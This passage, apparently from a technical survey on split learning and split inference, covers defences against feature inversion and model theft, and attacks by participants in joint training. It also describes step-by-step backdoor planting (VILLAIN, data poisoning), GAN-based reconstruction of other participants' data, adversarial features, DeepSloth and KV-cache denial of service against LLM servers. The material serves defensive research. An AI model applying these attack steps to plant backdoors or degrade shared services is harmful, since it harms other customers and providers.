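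The weakest penalty gave the best trade-off. With five server layers, it lowered the provider's accuracy by 1.3 points and the thief's by 2.8, and it more than doubled the reconstruction error. It therefore gave some protection to both the provider and the other customers.

Stronger penalties mostly hurt the original model. At the highest setting, it lost 6.7 points, and the reconstruction error fell most of the way back to its undefended level. With four server layers, the copy was never more than 2.4 points behind the original. Li and colleagues tested only Train-ME with 1,000 images, so these results don't show how the penalty affects attacks that use gradient queries or more data.

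### Deleting features at random

Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero before the device sends them:

z′ = z ⊗ M

Each entry of the mask M is 0 with probability r and 1 otherwise, and ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. Neural networks hold a lot of redundant information, so the server can often still classify the picture after the mask sets some entries to zero.

On CIFAR-10, He et al. used dropout to reduce the structural similarity (SSIM) between the reconstructions and the original inputs to below 0.25, while accuracy fell by less than 0.8 points. Deeper cuts needed less dropout. On handwritten digits, hiding the input took a dropout rate of 0.9 when the model was cut near the start, but only 0.2 when it was cut after the second pooling step.

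However, their attacker did not account for the defence. It searched for a picture whose features matched every number it received, including the zeros that dropout had inserted. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Breakable Is Privacy* that an inverse network can learn to fill such gaps, much as other networks learn to restore damaged pictures. A malicious customer can easily train one by applying dropout to features of their own images.

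In *Theoretical Insights in Model Inversion Robustness and Conditional Entropy Maximization*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested defences against this stronger kind of attacker, who had the defended model and all its training data. They cut VGG-11 after its second convolutional layer and narrowed the features to eight channels. Adding dropout lowered accuracy from 90.87 to 87.75 percent and raised the reconstruction error from 0.0041 to 0.0104. Another defence, PATROL, reached an error of 0.0293 with an accuracy of 89.58 percent.

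Dropout protects only the customers who use it. A customer who is copying f₂ controls their own device and can simply send complete features.

### Adding calibrated noise

Noise has the same limitation, since a thief can turn it off. It can still protect honest customers, but He and colleagues found that ordinary random noise protected them poorly. They could keep accuracy on handwritten digits above 95 percent only with noise so weak that reconstructions still had an SSIM above 0.4.

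Differential privacy offers a way to calculate how much noise to add. A randomized process M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two neighboring inputs x and x′ and any set of possible outputs S,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

A small ε means that an observer can't easily tell which input produced the output. Wang and colleagues, whose malicious edge node appeared in the previous section, apply this to features in three steps:

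1. The device scales down any channel whose largest value exceeds a limit C.
2. It divides the total privacy budget ε among the channels, giving more to those that usually carry more information. The provider estimates this in advance from about 500 images.
3. It adds random noise to each number in channel i, drawn from a Laplace distribution with scale 2C/εᵢ. Channels with a larger share of the budget therefore get less noise.

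VGG-16 was 82.64 percent accurate on CIFAR-10 with a budget slightly above 10, compared with what appears to be 86.69 percent without noise. The simpler method that Wang and colleagues used for comparison scored 56.56 percent. Some of the loss came from scaling down the channels, and even a very large budget didn't recover it.

The white-box attack produced unrecognizable reconstructions at privacy budgets (ε) of 10 to 30, and the inverse network did so below 500. A customer who can read f₁ can use the white-box attack, so the relevant range is 10 to 30. Even at ε = 10, the formal guarantee is weak, because one picture can be up to about 22,000 times as likely as another to produce a given set of features.

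The proof also seems to overstate the protection. It uses 2C as the limit on how much a whole channel can change between two inputs, but 2C is the limit for a single number. A channel with 8 × 8 numbers could change by up to 64 times as much, so its true ε could be up to 64 times the stated value.

Okada and Nishio recovered most of the accuracy lost to noise by training a small adapter network on the device to adjust the features before the noise is added. On CIFAR-10, accuracy stayed at about 88 percent with a noise standard deviation of 1.0. Without the adapter, it fell below 50 percent at a standard deviation of 1.1. Reconstructions were equally poor with and without the adapter, with an SSIM of about 0.04.

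This security test was easy to pass because the attacker had trained on features without noise. The adapter may also have worked partly by making the features larger, since its training objective doesn't penalize that. An attacker who had trained on similar features would also find the larger ones easier to distinguish from the noise.

Noise and dropout both protect less when the same input is sent repeatedly. If a security camera sends the same still scene 100 times with fresh noise, averaging the features makes the noise ten times smaller. If dropout removes a new random 60 percent of the features each time, only about 0.6 percent are missing from all of the first ten copies.

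### Training the features to be ambiguous

A provider can instead train f₁ to give similar inputs almost the same features. The conditional entropy H(x|z) measures how uncertain an observer remains about the input x after seeing the features z. Xia and colleagues proved that the average squared error per pixel value, ξ, of even the best possible attack satisfies

ξ ≥ (1/2πe) × exp(2H(x|z)/d)

where d is the number of values in the picture. Each extra half bit of uncertainty per value doubles this minimum. The result holds even for an attacker who knows f₁ and the kinds of pictures that customers send.

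Calculating H(x|z) directly for a real network is impractical, so Xia and colleagues use an approximation called conditional entropy maximization (CEM). They add a little Gaussian noise to the features, sort them into clusters, and train the model to reduce

L_C = Σⱼ πⱼ [−log πⱼ + ½ log(|Σⱼ + Σₚ| / |Σₚ|)]

Here, πⱼ is the share of features in cluster j, the matrix Σⱼ describes their spread, and Σₚ describes the spread of the noise. The vertical bars denote a determinant, which measures volume. The loss falls as the features within each cluster move closer together. Photographs of different cats, for instance, might then have features so similar that the noise hides most of the differences.

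CEM can be added to other defences. The table shows results for VGG-11 on CIFAR-10 test images. All the defended versions use the narrow eight-channel cut. PATROL adds layers to the client part, prunes it back to its original size, and trains it against a simulated attacker.

| Defence | Accuracy (%) | MSE | Accuracy with CEM (%) | MSE with CEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.86 | 0.0014 | – | – |
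| Narrow cut only | 90.87 | 0.0041 | 90.69 | 0.0058 |
| Dropout | 87.75 | 0.0104 | 87.53 | 0.0134 |
| PATROL | 89.58 | 0.0293 | 89.67 | 0.0335 |
| Noise and a simulated attacker | 87.78 | 0.0336 | 87.62 | 0.0355 |

Across the seven defences in the study, CEM raised the error on test images by an average of 12.9 percent without lowering accuracy, and it adds no work for the device after training. On FaceScrub, a face dataset, the increase was larger, at 40.1 percent, but the defences themselves lowered accuracy more there. The strongest combination reached 80.33 percent accuracy, compared with 86.69 percent for the undefended model.

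A provider can't judge how safe its model is from the mathematical minimum, because the minimum depends on the total uncertainty of the input pictures, which Xia and colleagues couldn't calculate and replaced with a constant. Squared error is also an imperfect measure of privacy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the best result in the table is a typical error of 19 percent of the brightness range, or a PSNR of about 14.5 dB. That is still above He and colleagues' rough threshold for a recognizable picture.

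CEM protects other customers but may make the model easier to copy. Xia and colleagues say the features should ideally contain only what the model needs for its task. In a classifier, f₁ would then separate the classes almost completely, and a thief who holds f₁ would need to copy only a simple last step. The experiments didn't measure whether copying becomes easier.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues propose SiftFunnel, a related defence against inversion that trains the features to be sparse and less correlated with the input. They report a reconstruction error about 30 percent higher than that of the best earlier defence, with an average accuracy loss of 3 percent.

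### Dividing the features among several servers

*From Split to Share* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes PrivDFS, which never gives any one server the complete features. The device runs a single convolutional layer, then blurs the features, mixes their channels and adds noise. It also shuffles the channels and rearranges patches of the picture before dividing the result into shares, normally three. Each share goes to a different server with its own ResNet-18, and the device combines the servers' partial outputs into an answer.

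Each of the three shares alone gave an accuracy between 8.5 and 10.8 percent on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10 percent. Liu, Wen and colleagues then trained a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to reconstruct pictures from one share. The SSIM fell from 0.952 for an ordinary split to 0.432 for one share on CIFAR-10, and from 0.840 to 0.129 on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. Getting similar privacy on CIFAR-10 from a deeper cut would take about 70 times as much computing on the device.

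The paper describes the method as having "no accuracy loss", but accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 96.79 to 92.53 percent. Rearranging the patches caused nearly all of that loss. Without this step, accuracy was 96.37 percent, but the SSIM of the reconstructions rose to 0.909. On CelebA, the full method lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Attackers with pictures from the same dataset did slightly better, reaching an SSIM of 0.472 on CIFAR-10. When Liu, Wen and colleagues trained the features against a simulated attacker of this kind, the SSIM fell to 0.268 with almost no further loss of accuracy.

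PrivDFS protects customers if the attacker reaches only some of the servers. Someone who steals one server's log gets one share of the features, but someone who records an unencrypted connection from the victim's device gets all of them. If one provider runs every server with the same passwords and software, a single break-in could also expose all the shares.

The provider gets no protection against copying. It has to run three networks instead of one, and each customer sees three partial outputs, while a simpler service might return one label. Liu, Wen and colleagues list the extra computing and the need to train the whole system for each new design as limitations. The current version only classifies, and they expect adapting it to generate text would be difficult.

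### A different client part for each customer

The defences so far leave every customer with the same f₁, so an inverse learned on one account still works on the others. A provider could prevent this by giving each customer a different f₁ or a secret transformation.

The simplest version reduces accuracy very little. The provider gives customer k a secret invertible matrix Q_k. The device sends Q_k z, and the server multiplies it by the inverse of Q_k before running f₂. An inverse network trained on another customer's features would receive numbers mixed in a way it wasn't trained on.

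An attacker who knows some of the victim's inputs could work out the matrix Q_k. They can calculate z with their own copy of f₁ and compare it with the stolen Q_k z. If each token has 4,096 features, 4,096 linearly independent pairs are enough to solve for Q_k. About 41 known prompts of 100 tokens each could supply them, as could long published instructions that a company puts at the start of every conversation. Changing the matrix often would make this harder, but would not help if the server logged the features after undoing the transformation.

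Liu, Wen and colleagues tested a more complicated version called PrivDFS-KD. A secret key determines how the device mixes and rearranges the features, and the provider trains one set of server networks to work with several keys. Even with the whole training set, an attacker couldn't transfer an inverse from one key to another. In their example, the SSIM was 0.77 with the right key and 0.19 with the wrong one.

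This is encouraging, but the accuracy cost rises with the number of keys:

| Server network | 2 keys | 4 keys | 8 keys | 16 keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 91.11% | 89.17% | 85.79% | 85.02% |
| ResNet-34 | 91.64% | 89.40% | 86.90% | 86.62% |

With 16 keys, a service with 1,000 customers would have about 62 on each key. If it assigned keys at random, an attacker would need about 54 accounts on average to collect all 16. They could then train an inverse for each key and keep the reconstruction whose features best matched the stolen ones. Operations that copy language models have run thousands of accounts, so opening 54 would not be a serious obstacle. To prevent this, a provider would need a separate key for every customer, but this design already loses about 7.5 points with 16 keys.

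The attacker in this test was also a server that had trained on a single key. A customer with several accounts could train one inverse on many keys and might find patterns that carry over to a new key.

Research on personalization shows that separate client parts can be practical. Okada and Nishio's adapter adds a correction S(z) to the features, giving each customer their own version without changing f₂. On a five-class task from CIFAR-100, it raised accuracy from 66.9 to 90.2 percent. It has about 443,000 parameters, and training it on the CIFAR-10 task took around 11 minutes, including communication.

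But adapting the client part for accuracy doesn't necessarily change it enough for security. When a customer needs little adaptation, S(z) shrinks toward zero and the features stay almost the same. In Okada and Nishio's inversion test, an attacker who had trained without the adapter did about equally well whether or not the victim used one. With no noise, the SSIM was about 0.5 in both cases. However, they used ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where the adapter had little to correct, and they didn't try one customer's inverse on another customer's adapted features. Qu and colleagues' attack on language models also suggests caution, since it recovered most tokens even when the attacker didn't know how the victim had fine-tuned the early blocks.

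In *Unsupervised Head Network Personalization for Split Computing via Federated Learning*, Horikawa and Nishio (2026) replace the original client part, which has 38,848 parameters, with one that has 5,080. Customers first train a shared version together, without labels, to reproduce the output of the provider's early layers. Each customer then adjusts it to their own images. The finished models' accuracy is within 3 to 5 points of the original's.

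That work measures accuracy and cost. Its design creates two problems for a provider that wants to use it for security. The server needs a separate set of connecting layers for each customer, which would make it harder to process different customers' requests together. During training, each customer also holds a copy of the provider's early layers, including some that would normally stay on the server.

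Giving each customer a different client part would mainly protect customers from one another. A thief could still copy f₂ from the replies, because they know how their own device produces the features it sends. To protect customers reliably, the provider would have to base the differences on randomly chosen secrets, because customers with similar images may otherwise end up with similar client parts. A convincing security test would train an inverse on many accounts and then apply it to a customer whose client part the attacker had never held.

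## Attacks when several customers train the same model

In joint training, a customer can change the model as well as study it, because each batch they send alters weights that the others then use. Petals avoids this by freezing the shared weights, but then its users' models can't learn from one another's data. Hospitals that want one model trained on all their patients' data have to accept updates from every hospital, and a dishonest one can use that access to learn about the others' data or plant errors in the model.

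### What one participant controls

In a two-part service, a participant chooses the inputs, the labels and the features z, and trains a copy of f₁ that other customers may later use. *SafeSplit* (Rieger, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2025) explains that participants control more in a U-shaped service. They compute the loss themselves, so they can send any gradient and the server will apply it to f₂. The same access helps a thief copy f₂, but here it also lets the participant change f₂'s weights.

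If customers take turns training the model and the provider discovers an attack only at the end of a round, it has to discard the work of everyone who trained after the attacker. It also can't simply compare customers' updates to identify the malicious one, because each customer started from a different version of the model.

The crudest use of this control is to ruin the model. In *TOFD*, Xie, Huang and Lyu (2026) trained a classifier of handwritten digits in split federated learning with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. Without an attack, its accuracy was about 95.6 percent. Altering the input images reduced this to 10.7 percent, which is close to guessing. Tampering with the weights of the client part reduced it to 18.6 percent, and false labels reduced it to 60.0 percent. Altering the features reduced it only to 91.9 percent, but to 75.0 percent when the clients held different mixes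 of digits.

Corrupted features can do more damage when customers train in turn. In *Pigeon-SL* (Park, Quek and Seo, 2025), four of 20 clients replaced most of each feature vector with noise, and a CIFAR-10 classifier failed to learn at all. Providers would notice failures like these, but the attacks below are harder to detect because the model can keep working.

### Generating examples of another participant's data

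*Unleashing the Tiger* (Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi, 2020) showed how one participant can learn what another's data looks like. It adapted an attack on federated learning, in which every participant holds the whole model. The attacker takes part in a U-shaped service with an honest server, and so holds f₁ and f₃.

The attacker chooses a target class that other participants have examples of, and trains a generator, G, to produce images of it. One training step for the generator works as follows:

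1. The attacker gets the latest f₁ and f₃, makes some images x with G, and sends z = f₁(x) to the server.
2. The server returns u = f₂(z). The attacker computes the class probabilities f₃(u) and the loss for the target label. The loss is low if the shared model classifies the images as the target class.
3. The attacker computes the gradient of this loss with respect to u, multiplies it by a tiny number, ε = 0.00001, and sends it to the server.
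4. The server updates f₂ and returns the gradient with respect to z. The attacker divides it by ε, carries it back through f₁ to the generator, and updates only G.

The attacker scales in step 3 to avoid changing f₂ while using it to score images. The gradient that the server returns shrinks in proportion to the one it receives, so the attacker can divide the returned gradient by ε to recover the full signal. The change to the weights of f₂ is 100,000 times smaller than it would be without the scaling.

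Between these steps, the attacker labels generated images as some other class and trains the whole model on them normally. This teaches the model to distinguish the generator's images from real members of the target class, so the generator has to make more realistic images. The honest participants unknowingly help, because their training on real examples improves the model that the attacker uses to score images.

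Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack for 10,000 training iterations with ten honest clients and one attacker, on MNIST digits and the AT&T collection of face photographs. The generator produced recognizable images of the target classes. They published samples for three target classes but no measure of similarity.

The attacker doesn't need to obtain the victim's features, which is the main obstacle to feature inversion, or get help from the server's operator, as a colluding client does. However, the attack recovers a typical member of a class, not an actual record. A typical "7" reveals nothing private, but in a face-recognition model, where each class is one person, a typical member is a likeness of that person. A class such as "pneumonia" covers many patients, so the generator would probably show what the disease looks like on an X-ray without reproducing anyone's scan.

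The paper does not test when the attack fails, but the attack's design implies some limits. It needs a model that is still training and a server that returns gradients. It also suits U-shaped services best. In a two-part service, the server computes the loss, so the attacker can't shrink the gradient, and every generator step would train f₂ to classify fake images as the target class.

The scaling trick is also fragile. If the server adds noise to the gradients it returns, dividing by ε multiplies that noise by 100,000. The attacker could reduce this amplification by choosing a larger ε, but that would change f₂ more. A provider could also look for unusually small gradients, although Pasquini and colleagues point out that honest clients produce them too when the model already classifies their examples confidently.

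### Testing whether a record was in the training data

A participant who already has a particular record can use a membership inference attack to try to find out whether someone else trained on it. If hospitals are training a model on patients with a rare disease, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

Models usually have a lower loss on examples they have trained on. In a U-shaped service, a participant can run a record through all three parts of the model and compute the loss without sending a gradient, so the test doesn't change the model. An unusually low loss compared with similar records suggests that the record was in someone's training data. With more than two participants, the test wouldn't show whose data contained the record.

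A more refined method uses a shadow model, which the attacker trains on their own data to imitate the target. The attacker knows which records the shadow model has seen, so they can train a classifier to recognize how a model responds to records it was trained on. *P3SL* (2025) reports a test of this method on a VGG-16 image classifier with seven clients. The attack's accuracy fell to about 50 percent, no better than guessing, when the shadow model had trained for a different number of passes through the data than the target. This offers little protection in joint training, because a participant can count the passes. A penalty on large weights also reduced the attack's accuracy to the level of guessing, and a provider could apply one whoever the attacker is.

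Research on membership inference in split models has mostly studied attacks by the server. *Membership inference attacks against split inference via knowledge transfer* (Yi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) considers a server that lacks f₁ and so can't query the complete model. The server instead attaches a substitute for f₁ to f₂. A customer already has f₁ and wouldn't need a substitute, which should make the attack easier, but the paper's experiments don't measure how well a customer's attack would work.

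### Planting a backdoor

A backdoored model gives the right answer to ordinary inputs and an answer of the attacker's choice to any input that contains a trigger:

F*(x) = the attacker's label if x contains the trigger, and F(x) otherwise

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is through the training data. The attacker adds a small pattern to some of their own pictures, gives them a wrong label and trains as usual. The model then gives that label to any customer's picture that contains the pattern. For example, someone could put the pattern on a sticker and fool every camera that uses the service.

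*ProtoGuard-SL* (2026) distinguishes attacks of this kind from those that alter the features directly. One of the latter, VILLAIN, targets vertical split learning, in which customers hold different facts about the same people. One company might know applicants' incomes and another their repayment records, while the server holds the labels. As Khan and Michalas note, the attacker doesn't need to know those labels. The attack has four steps:

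1. The attacker works out which training records probably belong to the target class, such as "approve the loan". A few labelled examples of their own help with this.
2. They add a fixed list of numbers, t, to the features of those records, sending z′ = z + λt. A larger λ makes the trigger stronger but easier to detect.
3. The server trains on z′ with the correct label and learns to associate t with approval.
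4. Later, the attacker adds λt to the features of an applicant whom the model should reject.

Every label is correct and the raw data is unchanged, so checking them would not reveal the attack. However, the attacker must supply the trigger each time. They can corrupt any decision to which they contribute features, but an honest customer's device would not normally produce the trigger by itself.

*SecureSplit* (Dou, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested VILLAIN with one malicious client out of four, which poisoned 1 percent of the training features. On CIFAR-10, the trigger worked 76 percent of the time, and accuracy on clean images was 84 percent. With three malicious clients out of eight, the trigger worked 97 percent of the time, and clean accuracy was 78 percent.

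Backdoors planted through the data did at least as well in a U-shaped service. In *ZORRO* (Sheybani, Rieger and colleagues, 2025), two of ten clients poisoned 75 percent of their own data. With ResNet-18, their trigger worked on 93.3 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, while clean accuracy fell from 74.6 to 70.6 percent. With VGG-11 instead, the trigger worked almost every time and clean accuracy didn't fall. On MNIST, though, clean accuracy dropped from 99.3 to 67.7 percent, so poisoning this heavily can expose the attacker.

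### Three kinds of defence

A provider can filter the features it receives, make customers prove that they have checked their own updates, or train several versions of the model and keep the best. The table compares one example of each.

| Defence | Malicious clients it allows for | Malicious clients in tests | Result on CIFAR-10 | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureSplit | Any number, if most training data is clean | 1 of 4, 3 of 8 and 2 of 10 | Backdoor success fell from 94% to 4% with 2 of 10 | "Minimal" running time |
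| ZORRO | Any share, with a clean starting model | 2 of 10 by default | Backdoor success fell from 93.3% to 4.5% | Under 10 seconds for 1 million client parameters |
| Pigeon-SL | A maximum number set in advance | Up to 9 of 20 | Training succeeded despite crude sabotage; no backdoor tests | About 1.6 times the client computing with 4 of 20 |

**SecureSplit** looks for features that lie far from the rest. Poisoned features differ only slightly from honest ones, so the server first compresses each feature vector to two numbers, using a method that keeps similar vectors close together. It then expands the result with a nonlinear function that exaggerates the remaining differences. Next, it finds the median of all the vectors and the smallest radius R around it that contains half of them. It keeps everything within

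R_adp = (1 + 1/(α + σ)) × R

where σ is the variance of the vectors and α is 1.5. Poisoning tends to spread the vectors out, so a high variance makes the filter stricter. If σ is 0.5, the server keeps vectors up to 1.5R from the median, but if σ is 8.5, it keeps only those within 1.1R.

The filter didn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs. Under VILLAIN with one malicious client in four, clean accuracy was 85 percent with the filter and 84 percent without it. Dou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the filter and searches for the strongest trigger that will pass it. That trigger worked 8 percent of the time with one malicious client in four, and 14 percent with three in eight. The attacker adjusted only the trigger's strength, so one who also shaped its direction to resemble honest features might do better.

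An earlier defence, SafeSplit, instead checks how the weights of the server's part, f₂, have changed after each customer's turn, and returns to an earlier version if the change looks suspicious. Rieger and colleagues designed it for services where fewer than half of the customers are malicious. Dou and colleagues compared SafeSplit with SecureSplit in a U-shaped service where two of the ten customers were malicious. The CIFAR-10 backdoor worked 32 percent of the time under SafeSplit and 4 percent under SecureSplit.

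**ZORRO** moves the inspection to the customers' devices, because the server in a U-shaped service never sees f₁ or f₃. Each customer receives the three most recent acceptable versions of these parts and trains a fourth. The customer then scores all four by separating each version's latest weight changes into coarse and fine patterns, as image compression does, and adding up the sizes of the coarse ones. Planting a backdoor tends to produce large coarse changes because it overrides what the model has already learned. The customer discards the version with the highest score, and the next customer continues from the one with the lowest. Small adjustments to the scores favour newer versions so that training continues to progress.

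A malicious customer would want to fake the scores, so ZORRO requires a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a computation is correct without revealing the data used. The customer proves to both the server and the next customer that they scored the real weights and discarded the right version. The proof fails and identifies a malicious customer if they cheat, and they will probably have to discard their own poisoned version if they follow the rules.

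Sheybani and colleagues tried several ways of disguising the backdoor, and none worked more than 6.2 percent of the time. In their main results, the backdoor's average success rate was unusually high on MNIST, at 37.0 percent, even though ZORRO had removed every poisoned version. The high average came from one run in three. The researchers conclude that an honest model happened to associate the trigger with the attacker's label, which is plausible.

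The traffic and computing time needed for the proofs depend on the size of the client part. Sheybani and colleagues measured less than 200 megabytes of traffic for proofs covering up to 10 million parameters. They timed the proofs on a server processor, and a phone would probably take longer. In a language model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 numbers per token, the embedding matrix alone has 131 million parameters. If traffic kept growing at the same rate, each turn could require up to about 2.6 gigabytes.

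**Pigeon-SL** assumes that at most N customers are malicious and doesn't try to identify them. The provider randomly divides all customers into N + 1 groups, so at least one group is entirely honest. With 20 customers and N = 4, there are five groups of four. Each group trains its own copy of the model. The provider measures each copy's loss on a shared set of test examples, keeps the copy with the lowest loss and forms new groups for the next round.

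A malicious customer could behave well during the test and then hand over damaged weights. To catch this, the first customer in each new group runs the test examples through the weights they received. At least one of these N + 1 customers is honest, so the server will detect a mismatch and can go back to another group's copy.

The method discards most of the customers' training. With N = 4, it keeps only a fifth of their updates each round. A faster version, Pigeon-SL+, compensates by training the winning group four more times. By Park and colleagues' formulas, this raises the customers' total computing to 2.4 times that of ordinary split learning. With N = 9, the figure is 3.1 times, and each group has only two members.

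Pigeon-SL also seems poorly suited to stopping backdoors. Park and colleagues tested it against false labels, noisy features and reversed gradients, all of which raise the loss on ordinary examples. Because a well-made backdoor doesn't raise that loss, a group containing the attacker could still have the lowest loss and be selected.

### Unusual customers and multiple accounts

An honest customer with unusual data can look like an attacker. *LightSplit* (2026) describes a detector that flags any client whose results differ from the average by more than three standard deviations. The detector found the one malicious client in ten when the clients had similar data. In single runs with more varied data, it flagged nobody. The malicious client was still the most unusual of the ten, but the honest clients varied so much that it did not cross the threshold.

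Xie and colleagues deal with this by comparing customers' features one class at a time and removing individual suspicious examples instead of discarding suspected customers entirely. They tested the method on MNIST with varied data, while 20 percent of customers altered both their inputs and their features. Accuracy was 81.8 percent, compared with 10.7 percent without a defence and 71.5 percent in a version that discarded malicious customers entirely. The method's accuracy fell as attackers became more common, from 91.0 percent with 5 percent of customers malicious to 79.1 percent with 25 percent.

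These shares also depend on each client being a separate person or company. In a consortium of hospitals, that is easy to check. In a service open to anyone with a credit card, one attacker could open enough accounts to supply most of the training data or to exceed the N that Pigeon-SL allows for. ZORRO is more robust in theory because it sets no limit on the share of malicious clients, but its accuracy still fell in tests as that share grew, because fewer honest customers were contributing data.

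## Harmful features sent to a running service

Freezing the weights stops customers from planting backdoors through training, but the provider's server still has to run f₂ on whatever they send. Each request contains a tensor, a grid of numbers with a set shape. The server normally can't tell whether f₁ computed those numbers from a real photograph or prompt, or the customer made them up.

To check that features z came from a real input, the server would have to find an x for which f₁(x) = z. This is a simple look-up with plain embeddings, but with a deeper cut the server would have to run a feature inversion attack on every request. Either method would reveal the input to the server, which defeats the purpose for customers who want privacy. Providers' filters for readable text or pictures therefore don't apply directly to features.

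### Wrong answers

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. For a picture x with the correct label y, the attacker looks for a change δ such that

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ σ

The limit σ keeps the change too small for a person to notice, and every pixel must stay within the range an image file allows. An attacker at the cut point alters the features instead of the pixels, looking for a δ such that f₂(z + δ) ≠ y. *Adversarial Attacks to Latent Representations of Distributed Neural Networks in Split Computing* (Zhang, Abdi and colleagues, 2023) points out that features have no natural limits except those of the number format.

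They compared the two kinds of attack on 1,000 ImageNet pictures that the models had classified correctly. One method, projected gradient descent (PGD), follows the model's gradients in small steps that raise the loss, and trims the change whenever it exceeds the limit. Another, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores and searches at random for changes that help. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each attack succeeded, and a larger ε allows a larger change.

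| Model and attack | ε | Pixels altered | Features after block 1 | Features after block 3 | Features after block 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, PGD | 0.003 | 98.8 | 50.3 | 22.3 | 6.5 |
| VGG-16, PGD | 0.015 | 99.9 | 98.5 | 93.5 | 35.2 |
| ResNet-152, PGD | 0.003 | 88.1 | 65.5 | 43.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-152, PGD | 0.015 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 98.5 | 7.3 |
| ResNet-152, Square Attack | 0.015 | 94.7 | 68.8 | 21.9 | 0.7 |

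Features were harder to attack than pixels, and deeper features were harder still, because a small change can grow as it passes through the layers and a later change has fewer layers left. Compressing ResNet-152's features to 12 channels also made them harder to attack and lowered accuracy only from 78.31 to 77.47 percent. Compressing them to three channels lowered accuracy to 70.01 percent and mostly made the attacks more successful again.

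These results are less reassuring for a shared service than they look. Zhang and colleagues also offer a proof that deeper features are more robust, but it compares changes that destroy the same amount of information, whereas the experiments compare changes of the same size. Features at different depths can have very different scales, so the same ε may be a large change at one layer and a negligible one at another. The attacker in the study also intercepts other people's features on an insecure network and wants to go unnoticed, whereas a customer who alters their own features has no reason to keep the change small.

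A customer who wants the answer "cat" can send the features of a cat. This affects only their own session and usually harms nobody else, but it matters when someone else relies on the answer. Suppose a bank's app runs f₁ on an applicant's phone and sends the features of their identity card to a server that checks for forgeries. The applicant controls the phone, so they can send any features the server accepts. If the bank received the picture itself, an employee could at least look at it later.

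An attacker can also harm other customers by submitting an altered picture for their devices to process. For example, a seller might upload an altered photograph of a banned product to a marketplace that uses the service to screen listings. The marketplace's device computes the features itself, so the seller has to alter the pixels and needs to know how f₂ will respond. To alter another customer's features directly, an attacker must be between that customer and the server, for example as a relay in a pool like Petals.

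### Testing the attack on a copy first

A surrogate model copied from the provider lets an attacker design adversarial pictures without sending any queries. Li and colleagues tested this on VGG-11 and CIFAR-10 with surrogates made by Train-ME from 1,000 training images. One method, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), changes every pixel in one step and succeeds if the original model gives any wrong answer. The other, targeted PGD, takes 50 smaller steps and succeeds only if the original model gives a particular wrong answer. The table shows how often pictures designed on the surrogate also fooled the original.

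| Layers on the server | FGSM (%) | Targeted PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 82.7 | 100 |
| 3 | 82.3 | 100 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 99.8 |
| 5 | 77.3 | 100 |
| 6 | 63.1 | 99.5 |
| 7 | 56.9 | 73.4 |
| 8 | 37.7 | 34.2 |

Attacks can work even when the copy is imperfect. With five server layers, a surrogate trained this way agreed with the original on 94.84 percent of test images, and every targeted attack worked. With eight, agreement fell to 71.79 percent, and about a third of the targeted attacks worked. Using the provider's own f₁ in the surrogate probably helps, because a change in the pixels then produces the same change in the features in both models.

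If the service answers gradient queries, the attacker doesn't need a copy, and a 50-step attack takes about 50 queries. A copy still helps an attacker who needs thousands of adversarial images or wants to avoid attention.

### Making the server work harder

Early-exit networks save time on easy inputs. They have small classifiers attached to several layers, and if a classifier's confidence score is high enough, the network returns that classifier's answer and skips the remaining layers. In a split model, the device can run the layers up to the first exit and contact the server only when the confidence score there is too low.

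Hong, Kaya and colleagues (2020) showed in *A Panda?* how to remove the computation that early exits save. Their attack, DeepSloth, alters a picture until every exit gives all the labels nearly equal probability, so no exit is confident and the network has to run to the end. Ordinary adversarial examples don't have this effect, because they often make an early exit confident in a wrong answer.

In one test of a device-cloud split, a round trip to a nearby cloud server took about 11 milliseconds. The average network delay per picture is roughly 11 milliseconds multiplied by the share of pictures that the device sends to the server.

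| Dataset | Sent to the cloud normally | Average delay | Sent under attack | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.5 ms | 96% | About 11 ms |
| Tiny ImageNet | 67% | 7.4 ms | 99.97% | About 11 ms |

The delay therefore rose about 22-fold on CIFAR-10 but by only half on the harder dataset, where the device already sent most pictures to the cloud. Hong and colleagues' headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times is instead the ratio of the added delay to the 2 milliseconds the attacker spent altering each picture on a data-center graphics card.

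DeepSloth assumes that the attacker can alter someone else's pictures, for example by compromising a camera. A malicious customer can burden the server without this attack by making their own device send every input. The attack becomes more useful to them if f₂ also has exits and the provider charges a flat price per request. The customer could then adjust z until none of f₂'s exits is confident, and send the same features repeatedly.

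Training the model on altered pictures gave limited protection. Hong and colleagues scored early stopping from 0, when no input stops early, to nearly 1, when most stop very early. The DeepSloth attack lowered the score of an undefended VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.01. The best defended version scored 0.44 under attack, but its accuracy on ordinary pictures was 72 percent, compared with 89 percent for the undefended model. Hong and colleagues suggest flagging users whose requests bypass the exits unusually often. A provider could also charge for each request according to how many layers it uses.

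### Crowding out other customers

Researchers have tried to slow down language models by writing prompts that produce extremely long answers. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* that this hardly affects other users of a modern server. When half to three quarters of the requests were malicious, ordinary users waited only 3 to 5.7 percent longer for their first token. The server can admit a new request whenever another finishes, so a long answer occupies one place in the batch without holding up the rest.

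They then attacked the server's memory. Every token of an unfinished request takes up space in the KV cache. The attacker first fills the cache with requests that produce long answers. vLLM admits requests in order of arrival by default, so if the next one doesn't fit, every request behind it has to wait, even short ones. The attacker then adds small requests that push the server just over its memory limit, so it has to suspend a running request and later recompute or reload that request's cache. The attacker judges how full the cache is from the pauses between tokens in the answers they receive.

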